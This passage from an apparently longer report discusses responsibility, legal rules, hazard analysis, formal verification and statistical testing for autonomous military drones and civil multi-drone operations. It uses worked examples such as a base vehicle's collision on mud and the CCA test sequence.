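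Even then, the commander may have known that the software was unpredictable in general. A commander who knew this and chose to launch it anyway can be blamed for that choice. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons altogether. These replies leave a smaller group of true accidents, which also happen with ordinary machines, for instance when a hidden crack breaks a wing. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for such an accident, but somebody can still investigate it and compensate the victims.

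Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states that use unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. These rules could apply without proof that any individual intended the harm. They would be especially useful for missions without a radio link, where all human control takes place before launch. But a state or company may pay and continue as before, so the rules should supplement individual responsibility rather than replace it.

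### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the system and the organisation behind it. This is usually the person nearest to the failure, who could barely influence what happened. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

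An operator who supervises several vehicles can easily be blamed for harm they had no time to prevent. In the earlier example of an unexpected turn, the operator needed 15 seconds to respond. If the aircraft causes harm after 10 seconds, an inquiry may still conclude that the operator "failed to intervene", because the operator's job was to supervise and the station had a stop button.

Devitt uses the term "cooked apple" for a sane and willing soldier whose diminished role in a complex system has taken away the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. A "bad apple", by contrast, knows the rules and breaks them. On Devitt's account, a cooked apple is not responsible for the decision.

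If this excuse were easy to get, operators would have less reason to watch carefully. Every large system is complex, and even an operator who slept through an alarm could claim to have had a diminished role. An operator may also have influenced the outcome before the final seconds by granting the permission, ignoring earlier warnings or agreeing to supervise too many vehicles.

A fair inquiry therefore has to establish what the operator could have done. One way is to show the same events to other trained operators in a simulator. If only two out of 20 catch the fault in time, it makes little sense to blame the operator on duty, and the design of the job should be examined. If 18 do, there is more reason to question the operator's conduct. People in a simulator expect something to happen, so the test will tend to make the operator on duty look worse than is fair.

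Misplaced blame can also make a system less safe. Devitt warns that people who cannot keep up with fast software may avoid intervening even when things seem to be going badly, because they would then be blamed for what they did. An organisation that punishes the nearest operator after each accident may discourage other operators from intervening.

### The US rule on human judgement

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive also includes the department's principles for artificial intelligence, under which its personnel remain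 responsible for the technology's development, deployment and use.

The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". Under the 2023 version, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on. The directive allows such weapons, though most need a review by senior officials first. The human judgement can therefore come before the launch, so force can be pre-authorised.

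The limits must also work without the operator. A weapon must complete an engagement within a time, an area and other constraints consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. In the case of the scattered tanks, this suggests that a swarm that can no longer find the approved formation should get further input from the brigade, or end the engagement if it has no link.

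There is no official definition of how much judgement is "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US government explained in 2016 that it had kept the phrase flexible because the right amount depends on the situation. This is reasonable, since a ship defending itself against missiles and a drone hunting for vehicles in a town need different rules. But the flexibility also makes it hard to show that anybody has broken the rule. Commanders could reduce this problem by recording, for each mission, which judgements they made and when.

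The directive's wording may change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. The deadline fell in early September, but no revised text seems to have been made public by early December, so the January 2023 version appears to be current. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risk that a quick revision would reduce commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over force.

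The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to put the principle into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft from June that would require "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Systems would need human supervision, a way to stop them and records of how they selected targets. The House committee's version was less specific, and it was uncertain whether the draft would pass Congress.

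The test pilot Greg Search expects people to keep the decisions about targets and weapons for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). The directive would let the Pentagon change this after a senior review, so which decisions people keep depends on policy as well as on what the software can do. The same is true of other drones. Anduril's Altius, for example, can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but its operators have had to make the final decision to engage.

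### Feasible precautions

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, whatever weapon they use. They must verify that the target is military, choose a method of attack that keeps harm to civilians as low as possible, judge whether the expected harm would be excessive, and cancel or suspend the attack if new information casts doubt on it. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts a similar standard through customary law.

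The word "feasible" makes the duty depend on the circumstances. The law requires diligence, not success, and judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them at the time. A mistake may be lawful for a pilot who has only seconds to look at a target but unlawful for someone who has ten minutes.

In the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), the lawyer Davit Khachatryan applies this to autonomous wingmen such as Anduril's Fury jet, which the Air Force calls the YFQ-44A. These drones can fly ahead of a crewed fighter, draw enemy fire and extend what the pilot can see. The pilot then has more time and better information, and so can be legally required to take more care. Khachatryan calls this the "accountability paradox".

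Suppose a pilot dodging missiles has four seconds to look at a truck and mistakes it for a rocket launcher. If a drone draws the missiles away, giving the pilot perhaps 40 seconds and a second camera angle, the same mistake is much harder to excuse.

The argument depends on what counts as "reasonably available". Suppose one of eight drones photographed children next to the truck, but the picture was number 212 in a queue and the pilot could not realistically have reached it in time. If the law counted every stored picture against the pilot, each additional sensor would increase the pilot's liability, and a rule meant to protect civilians would make the pilot a moral crumple zone. It would be fairer to hold the pilot responsible only for what a trained pilot could take in with that display and workload. Those who designed the display and decided how many drones each pilot should have would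 answer for the rest. The article takes a similar position, making the legal benefit depend on design and training as well as on the pilot.

It also warns that pilots will come to trust a wingman that has performed well, and that investigators may fault them for missing signs of a jammed or spoofed sensor. As the experiments with decision aids showed, people miss such signs most easily when the system is usually right.

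The duty is hard to meet when an attack is approved in advance. A commander can choose a smaller warhead, or a time when the road is usually empty, hours before the attack, but the target has to be verified, and the attack cancelled in case of doubt, close to the moment of attack. If nobody will be in contact then, the software has to be able to do both, or the commander should restrict the attack to a place where civilians are very unlikely to appear, such as a closed area of open sea. If neither is possible, the permission to attack should end when the communication link is lost.

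### A false alarm and an injured bystander

Suppose that at 22:00 the operator at the base gives an unarmed ground vehicle permission to respond if the north fence sensor raises an alarm. The vehicle may drive 400 metres along a dirt road to the sensor at up to eight metres per second, braking for anyone in its way. At 02:10 a deer brushes against the fence and triggers the alarm. The alarm is fresh, nobody has booked maintenance work, and the permission is still in force. The vehicle sets off and hits a contractor who is walking back to the gate.

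The vehicle's camera can detect a person in the dark from 15 metres. To stop, it needs

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

At eight metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of four metres per second every second, the vehicle stops in 12 metres on dry ground, 4 while reacting and 8 while braking. But it has rained since midnight, and on mud the vehicle brakes only half as hard. It now needs 4 + 16 = 20 metres to stop, and it hits the contractor at about 4.5 metres per second. If it had been travelling at six metres per second, it would have stopped in 12 metres even on mud.

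The mistake that caused the injury was setting a speed limit that ignored the weather. The false alarm explains why the vehicle was on the road, but a real intruder would have led to the same collision. False alarms still matter to the person who approved the permission for general use, because if only one alarm in ten is real, nine out of ten drives expose people to this risk for no benefit.

All three premises of the carry-over argument seem to hold for the operator, who knowingly authorised the drive, could foresee that somebody might be on the road, and set conditions that were met. The operator therefore owes an explanation. Whether the operator deserves blame depends on what each person knew about the mud:

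| What the investigation finds | Who has most to answer for |
|---|---|
| Nobody tested the vehicle on wet ground. | The testers, and the approver who accepted the tests |
| The testers reported the longer stopping distance, but no limit or warning followed. | The approver |
| The operator's screen displayed "Dry ground only" and a forecast of rain. | The operator, though the writer could have built in the limit |
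| A software update after the tests lengthened the reaction time. | Whoever released the update without a new test |

The supervisor, here the same operator, could have done almost nothing after the camera detected the contractor, because the collision came 2.3 seconds later and the operator needs 15 seconds to respond.

The base's safety rules and ordinary negligence law are more relevant to the accident than Directive 3000.09, which excludes unarmed vehicles, or the rules on precautions in attack, which do not apply to a drive along a fence. The base chose to use the vehicle and benefits from it, so the contractor should not have to wait for compensation until investigators have ranked everybody's mistakes.

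The investigators can choose between the findings in the table only if the right records exist. For autonomous wingmen, the Lieber Institute article calls for a tamper-evident package that includes the software version and configuration, the sensor data the pilot received, the times of warnings and a record of human overrides or hesitations. Liang reports that the Senate draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For the accident at the base, the investigators would need much the same material, plus the permission itself.

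| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The permission stored on the vehicle, who granted it and when | Whether the vehicle followed the current version or an old one, as the Reaper did in 2017 |
| Test reports, and who received them | Who knew about the stopping distance on mud |
| Software version and settings | Whether anything changed after the tests |
| Data from the fence sensor, camera, wheels and brakes | What triggered the drive, and when the vehicle could have detected the contractor |
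| The operator's screen and every command, with times | Whether the operator had a warning and enough time to act |
| Earlier false alarms and near misses | Whether somebody should have changed the permission before |

With the camera data and the exact software version, engineers can replay the drive and test whether a lower speed would have prevented the collision. This is useful even if nobody can explain in detail why the software made each decision. The vehicle should send copies of its most important data to the base as it drives, because a crash may destroy the data on board. If the vehicle is out of contact, the permission and the test reports may be the only records that survive.

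Records can also mislead. A log entry showing that a warning appeared at 02:10:31 doesn't prove that the operator read it. The station's clock and the vehicle's also have to agree. If the station's clock is three seconds behind, a warning that appeared 2.3 seconds before the collision will seem to have appeared 5.3 seconds before it, and the operator will seem to have had longer to react.

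## Testing before use

The ground vehicle at the base hit the contractor because it needed 20 metres to stop on mud. A few braking runs on a wet track would have revealed this before anyone gave the vehicle permission to drive, but they would not have revealed a badly written play or a confusing display. Testers have to answer four separate questions about a play or a permission, because a favourable answer to one is little evidence about the others.

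| Question | How the fence search could fail | Where testers look |
|---|---|---|
| Does the play do what its author meant? | The aircraft searches the right square but never transmits its pictures. | The plan itself, and simulated runs of it |
| Does the software stay within its limits? | The aircraft crosses a no-fly zone on the way to the fence. | Formal checks, and tests of the runtime monitor |
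| Can the operator supervise it? | The operator takes the launch for a colleague's play and cancels it. | Trials with operators |
| Does all this hold in real conditions? | The camera cannot pick out a person in fog. | Flights and large exercises |

### Unsafe commands and missing feedback

A hazard analysis gives testers a list of things to try. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding potential accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. Many older methods start with a part that might break and work out the consequences, so they can miss these accidents.

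STPA treats safety as a matter of control. The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. They go through the commands one by one and ask how each could be dangerous. Finally, they look for reasons why a person or a program would give the dangerous command anyway. A command can be dangerous in four ways, illustrated here with the order to launch the search aircraft:

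| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed. | An intruder sets off the alarm, but the permission has expired and the operator thinks it is still in force. |
| It causes harm when given. | The aircraft takes off while a helicopter is landing next to the runway. |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. | The aircraft takes off before it has loaded the no-fly zones. |
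| It stops too soon or lasts too long. | The search continues until there is too little fuel to return. |

*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) works through an example based on the X-47B, an uncrewed jet that can land on aircraft carriers. A "waveoff" command, which aborts the landing, is dangerous when the aircraft has too little fuel for another approach. The software might still give the command if the aircraft is slipping sideways through the air at altitude, because it treats this as a sign of a strong crosswind at the landing site. It has no wind measurement from the site itself because the designers considered one redundant.

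The remote operator could force the aircraft to land but sees no need to, because a report from the ground describes the crosswind as acceptable. When the aircraft aborts, the operator requests another landing, and the software aborts that one for the same reason while the fuel runs down. Both the operator and the software act sensibly on the information they have. Testing each separately might not reveal the fault, because it lies in the information that isn't passed between them.

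### The loyal wingman study

A "loyal wingman" is an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a crewed fighter, so the pilot and the aircraft's software each make decisions that affect the other. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*, analyse such teams with an extended form of STPA that examines nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. Good communication is not enough for good coordination, because a pilot and a drone can exchange clear messages about two targets and still attack the same one if neither has the authority to divide the targets between them.

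In a master's thesis, *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design Advanced Autonomy*, Pennington (2024) applied the method to a loyal wingman on a mission to control the air. The analysis produced 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, from which Pennington derived 83 design considerations. According to slides by Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024), *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, building the model took 54 hours, and the later steps required more creativity and knowledge of the system.

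This analysis costs much less than a flight test, but the count of 290 scenarios doesn't measure safety, because a more imaginative analyst might have found 350 in the same design. STPA doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, so the list alone doesn't show which ones deserve the most testing. Since the analysis was done on paper, it provides no evidence that an aircraft built to the 83 considerations would have fewer accidents.

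The scenarios are more useful when testers turn them into trials. Suppose that in one scenario the pilot believes the drone is holding its position, but the drone has already received an order to leave. Testers can delay the drone's status message by ten seconds in a simulator and see whether pilots notice.

In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to people learning to supervise up to three real drones. Their five-day course for the Norwegian military had a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Trainees alternated between directing the mission and looking after the aircraft. When they switched roles, they sometimes could not tell whether a colleague's message was an order or a suggestion, which delayed tasks. Alerts such as "new detection"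 worked well but sometimes came so often that trainees missed other things.

The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when the link failed or a battery ran low. The software stayed within its limits, but trainees could not predict which sensor it would favour or whether it would carry on with a task. Stensrud and colleagues warn that the simulator lacked real stress and time pressure, so coordination learned there may not carry over to flying. Their analysis concentrated on two sessions on one day, one of them cut short by gusts, so it can identify problems but not establish how common they are.

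*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) points to a general reason for such problems. A person and an autonomous system each observe, decide and act in their own cycle, possibly at very different speeds. In the example of sixteen vehicles, the operator looks at each vehicle every 320 seconds, and the vehicle's software may change the plan many times between looks. Designers can analyse this mismatch before they build anything, when a missing message is easy to add.

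### Checking every case in a plan

A trial shows what happened once, while formal verification uses logic to establish what can happen in every case covered by a mathematical model of the system.

For example, under the fence permission described earlier, a search aircraft that has lost contact for 30 seconds must return to its holding point. A simple model could give the aircraft five phases (parked, flying out, searching, holding and landing), a link that works or does not, three levels of fuel, and a permission that is in force or has ended, which makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible states. A program called a model checker can follow every possible step between states and look for a path that breaks a requirement, such as "an aircraft that takes off always lands before its fuel runs out".

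It would find one quickly. The alarm sounds, the aircraft takes off, the link fails, and the aircraft returns to its holding point. The permission doesn't specify what to do there if contact never returns, so unless a built-in default applies, the aircraft circles until it runs out of fuel. Adding the line "Land when the fuel falls to the reserve" removes the fault. A tester might have needed many flights to find it, because in most of them the link would have come back.

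The number of combined states grows quickly with the size of the team. If each aircraft has 60 states, two aircraft have 3,600 combined states and six have about 47 billion. Practical tools avoid listing every state separately, but large teams are still hard to check completely.

Some questions involve continuous quantities such as wind, which do not come in a short list of states. A constraint solver, the kind of program that the rules engine in Grosvenor and colleagues' GURU system uses, can search a whole range of values for one that breaks a rule, or prove that there is none. Take a drone that flies at 20 metres per second and has to visit a bridge 12 kilometres away and return, with a battery that lasts 30 minutes. With a wind of w metres per second blowing along the route, the flight takes

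12,000 / (20 − w) + 12,000 / (20 + w) seconds

The flight takes 20 minutes in still air and just under 27 at a wind speed of 10. At 12 it would take more than 31, so the drone doesn't get home. Ten successful flights in light winds would not reveal this limit, but the solver would find it at once, and the author could add it to the play.

Any such proof applies to the real drone only as far as its model is accurate. If the real battery lasts only 25 minutes in the cold, the drone will come down in the river even though the proof is correct. A proof also shows only that a plan satisfies the requirement as written. If the author forgot to require that the drone transmit its pictures, a plan that never transmits them will pass.

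### Contracts between programs

Checking a whole aircraft as one model is usually too difficult, so engineers divide the work with assume-guarantee contracts. Each component guarantees something about its behaviour, provided that certain assumptions hold. The geofence monitor described earlier could rest on these three:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Satellite signals are available. | A position every second, correct to within 10 metres |
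| Autopilot | The speed is no more than 250 metres per second. | The aircraft is in a 60-degree banked turn within two seconds of the command. |
| Monitor | It receives such a position every second, and the autopilot turns as promised. | The aircraft never crosses the fence. |

Engineers verify each component against its own contract, then check that the contracts fit together. The first two guarantees in the table satisfy the monitor's assumptions, but no component guarantees the remaining two assumptions, that satellite signals are available and that the aircraft stays below 250 metres per second. The designers must either add something that guarantees them or forbid flight when either might not hold. Much of the method's value comes from finding such unmet assumptions.

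Contracts also show what a change affects. Suppose a new navigation program reports the position every two seconds instead of every second. In the extra second, the aircraft can fly another 250 metres towards the fence before the monitor detects this. The program may be better in every other way, but it does not meet the monitor's assumption, and engineers can discover this without a flight.

These contracts are different from working agreements, which are sometimes also called contracts. A working agreement can give the operator the authority to approve every launch, but it cannot guarantee that the operator will look at the screen. If a monitor is safe only when somebody answers within 15 seconds, trials with people need to show that somebody will. The waits that Cummings and Mitchell measured suggest that the answer would often come later. Entering "operator responds in 15 seconds" in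 the table above would be a serious mistake, because it would treat the operator as another component with a verified guarantee.

### The test sequence for Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Tests of the software for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) begin with everything simulated and replace one simulated part after another with the real thing.

| Stage | What is real | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
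| Simulation | The autonomy software | Bad decisions, including in rare situations |
| Tests with real hardware | The flight computer and sometimes the radios | Delays, overloads and faulty connections |
| Flights with a person ready to take over | The aircraft, its sensors and the weather | Differences between the simulated aircraft and the real one |
| Large exercises | Other crews and busy radio networks | Failures of communication and coordination |

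**Simulation and hardware.** Most of the learning takes place in simulation, where a crash damages no aircraft. However, the software may learn the simulator's peculiarities. Search, the test pilot, advises operators to compare the quality of sensor data in training with the quality in live missions. Next, the software runs on the real flight computer with simulated sensor signals. A command that took a hundredth of a second on a desktop machine may take half a second on the flight computer. D'Urso reports that before an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in October, Anduril had said that this kind of control had progressed through tests with simulated and real hardware. The company's statement establishes the order of the tests but not how many faults each one found.

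In July 2023, software trained by trial and error flew an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet. A remote pilot could switch the software off at any time. The aircraft's computer reduced any command that was too large and switched the software off if the speed or altitude left a permitted range. Before the flight, the test squadron used STPA to check whether these safeguards would be enough for software that might do anything at any moment. Bowers and Thomas report three main weaknesses.

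The limits applied to each command separately. If the software may roll the aircraft at 30 degrees per second, it can turn the aircraft upside down in six seconds. A pull on the controls that would be harmless in upright flight then points the nose at the ground. The limits also did not depend on earlier commands, so swings from side to side could keep growing.

Testers could not easily change the limits that triggered the automatic switch-off, so they could test it only by flying to the real edge of the safe range. If they could have raised a minimum altitude of, say, 1,000 metres to 5,000 for one day, they could have tested the same mechanism four kilometres above the real limit.

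The last weakness was that the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the software was doing. The display could show "autonomy mode" when the software was not in control. A pilot could therefore wait for the software to correct a dive when nothing was flying the aircraft.

The analysis took 11 days in three sessions, including training. By then the design was fixed, so the squadron had to compensate for some of the weaknesses with test procedures, which Bowers and Thomas call heavy-handed. They recommend using STPA during design. They judge the safeguards as a whole effective but imperfect, which seems fair, since a person watching one aircraft can make up for many weaknesses that an operator with eight could not.

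Testers can also fly a mechanism before anybody relies on it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes Have Raider, a test programme from about 2015 in which an automatic collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have taken over, while a human safety pilot kept the aircraft apart. Testers can compare such a record with the pilot's actions and count missed dangers and false alarms. The same method would suit a new permission. For a month, the software could log each launch it would have made, and the operator could check the list before granting the software any authority.

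In the first live flight of the CCA software, Search had to take over after a wrong turn. CCAs were flying alongside crewed fighters by September 2026, but Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, wrote that real trials of teaming were still to come. The flight directed by an F-22 pilot followed in October, and the first formation flight in November.

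**Emerald Flag.** In early December, four CCAs flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, an exercise that concentrates on communications and command. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett of the unit preparing CCAs for service. Bartlett expected the first live demonstration of the whole chain from command to result, with the drones joining older and newer fighters in an attack on enemy air power. The exercise was also meant to check basics, such as whether the radio and the button for designating a target work. Bartlett said the CCA part would be small, and as of 3 December there were no results.

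The MQ-28, a similar Australian drone, had already flown in a US-led exercise in the Pacific (Novelly, 2026, *An Australian CCA flew in a Pacific exercise*). It has a different manufacturer and isn't part of the US programme, so its success is weak evidence about the American aircraft.

The Air Force ordered both American types into production in June, before a fighter pilot had directed either in flight, and wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032. The software is separate from the aircraft and can be improved after delivery, which reduces the risk of ordering this early. However, tests could show that the aircraft need more hardware, such as another sensor or a second radio, after many have already been built.

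### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the Air Force requires a play to fail less than once in 1,000 calls. If the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is 0.999ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, testers need enough flawless trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

Smaller numbers of successes rule out much less than people tend to expect.

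| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that they rule out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | Above 53% |
| 30 | Above 9.5% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% |

DARPA's CODE programme ended with four successful runs. Software that fails half the time could also succeed four times in a row, but the many simulated runs and earlier flights make such a high failure rate unlikely.

If one trial fails, testers need about 4,740 trials in total with no second failure, rather than 2,995. If they repair the fault, they have a new version of the software and, strictly speaking, the count starts again.

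The trials also have to be independent. Running a simulated mission 2,995 times with the same map, wind and intruder may count as only one trial. Six aircraft with identical software on the same flight don't count as six trials either, because a fault that affects one is likely to affect them all.

A failure rate also belongs to particular conditions. Suppose there are 20 plays, five types of vehicle, four kinds of weather and three states of the radio link, which makes 1,200 combinations. Proving the same rate for each one would take

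1,200 × 2,995 = 3,594,000 trials

At 20 minutes each, the flights would take one aircraft 137 years without a break. A simulator running a thousand times faster than real time would finish in 50 days, but the accuracy of its estimated failure rate depends on how closely it resembles the world. Testers can use real flights to check that resemblance. If the simulator predicts that an aircraft will stay within 20 metres of its route in a crosswind, 30 flights in crosswinds are a reasonable check of the prediction, though far too few to establish how often the play fails.

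Testers can also reduce the number of combinations, most easily by forbidding some. If each play may use only two types of vehicle in two kinds of weather, 240 combinations remain instead of 1,200. If one monitor enforces a geofence for all 20 plays, engineers can verify it once instead of 20 times, as long as its assumptions hold in every play.

Many faults occur when only two conditions are combined, such as one type of vehicle and a lost link. A set of 100 well-chosen trials is enough to include every pair of conditions at least once. These trials find faults efficiently, but one trial of each pair shows very little about how often a play fails, and the set can miss a fault that needs three conditions.

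Another approach is to draw 2,995 trials at random, in the proportions in which the combinations will occur in use. If all succeed, testers can conclude with the same confidence as before that the average failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But the average can meet the requirement even if the play always fails in one combination. Suppose the 1,200 combinations are equally common, and the play fails every time for a small drone searching in fog without a link but works in all the others. The average failure rate is then 1 in 1,200. The random trials would have about a 92% chance of including the bad combination. Testers who find it should forbid it, even if the average is good enough.

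Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how often people use the play. If 50 bases each used it on three flights a night, that rate would allow up to 55 failures a year. That may be acceptable if a failure means a missed search, but not if it means a collision.

### After a software update

All these results apply only to the software version the testers used. Search points out that an agent with "ten thousand years of perfect training data" would still make a mistake if the latest update contained a bug. But repeating every trial after every update would delay repairs and leave aircraft flying with faults that engineers already know how to fix.

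A practical compromise is to concentrate testing on what has changed. Engineers can use the contracts between components to find which guarantees an update affects. They can also run the old and new versions through the same recorded situations. If the two versions choose the same action in 9,700 of 10,000 situations, people can examine the other 300. When the new version turns the aircraft differently, the recording can't show what would happen next, so the simulator has to continue the mission from that turn.

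Dividing the software into small programs makes testing easier. In GURU, engineers validate and register each narrow program separately, so they can add one without disturbing those that already work. They still have to test the programs together, because two programs that are each correct can rest on conflicting assumptions.

An update can pass every safety test and still confuse the operator, for instance by changing a familiar search pattern. Operators therefore need to see important changes in a simulator before encountering them on a mission, and testers should watch how they react.

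### What US military rules require

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic tests, during development and under operational conditions. A weapon has to work as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. After later changes, testers must repeat enough of the tests to show that critical safety features still work. The directive does not set a number of trials or an acceptable failure rate, so two programmes could comply while producing very different amounts of evidence.

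Most autonomous weapons need senior review twice, before formal development and again before they enter service. The testing rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected and normally need no senior review. Search writes that the directive technically covers CCAs. If people still make the decisions about targets, as Search expects, a CCA could enter service without senior review but would still need the tests.

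According to Grosvenor and colleagues' summary, a presidential memorandum from June 2026 also requires AI in military and intelligence use to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable under rigorous testing. These aims are sensible, but "steerable" and "robust" can be tested only once someone defines how to measure them. For a search play, "steerable" might mean that the aircraft obeys a cancellation within two seconds in 999 of 1,000 cases.

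Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of manuals for flying CCAs, but Search, who reviewed them, still thinks supervision needs its own manual. Weapons rules thus deal mostly with the software and its limits, much less with whether a person can supervise it.

### Civil approval to fly several drones

US civil rules, by contrast, start with the pilot. Under Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules for small commercial drones, nobody may pilot more than one drone at a time. The FAA can waive this limit if the applicant shows that the operation will be safe. Light-show companies use such waivers to fly hundreds of drones under one pilot. But each drone in a show follows a fixed script over an area the organisers have cleared, so a good record with shows is little evidence that drones choosing their own routes over a town can be flown safely this way.

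Under Part 107, a company that wants one person to fly five drones out of sight needs two waivers, one for flying several drones at once and one for flying beyond the pilot's sight. It has to make a convincing case for each operation. This lets the FAA look closely at unusual plans, but it is slow for a business that wants to do the same thing in 200 towns.

A proposed FAA rule, Part 108, would make it routine to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) reports that operators could fly drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds below 400 feet without individual waivers, compared with a limit of 55 pounds under Part 107. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, operators with a certificate could fly larger aircraft and fleets but would need a training programme and further safety procedures. Permission to operate a large fleet does not show how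 many drones one person can supervise. A company with 100 drones in the air and five people watching them would need evidence that one person can manage 20, but with 50 people each would watch only two.

The rule is not yet in force. The FAA published its proposal in August 2025, nearly 11 months late, and sent a final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026. Harrison (2026) notes in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the text was not public at that point. The FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule, which was still under review on 8 December, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

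The most disputed part of the proposal would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones in some circumstances. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions, including aircraft near airports and over the most densely populated areas. AOPA, an association of private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts.

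The outcome affects how many drones one person can supervise. An operator with one drone might listen to the local radio frequency and watch a camera feed for small aircraft without transmitters. Nobody can do that for 20 drones in 20 places, so the drones would have to detect such aircraft themselves. AOPA's version would make each drone more expensive, but it would relieve the operator of this task.
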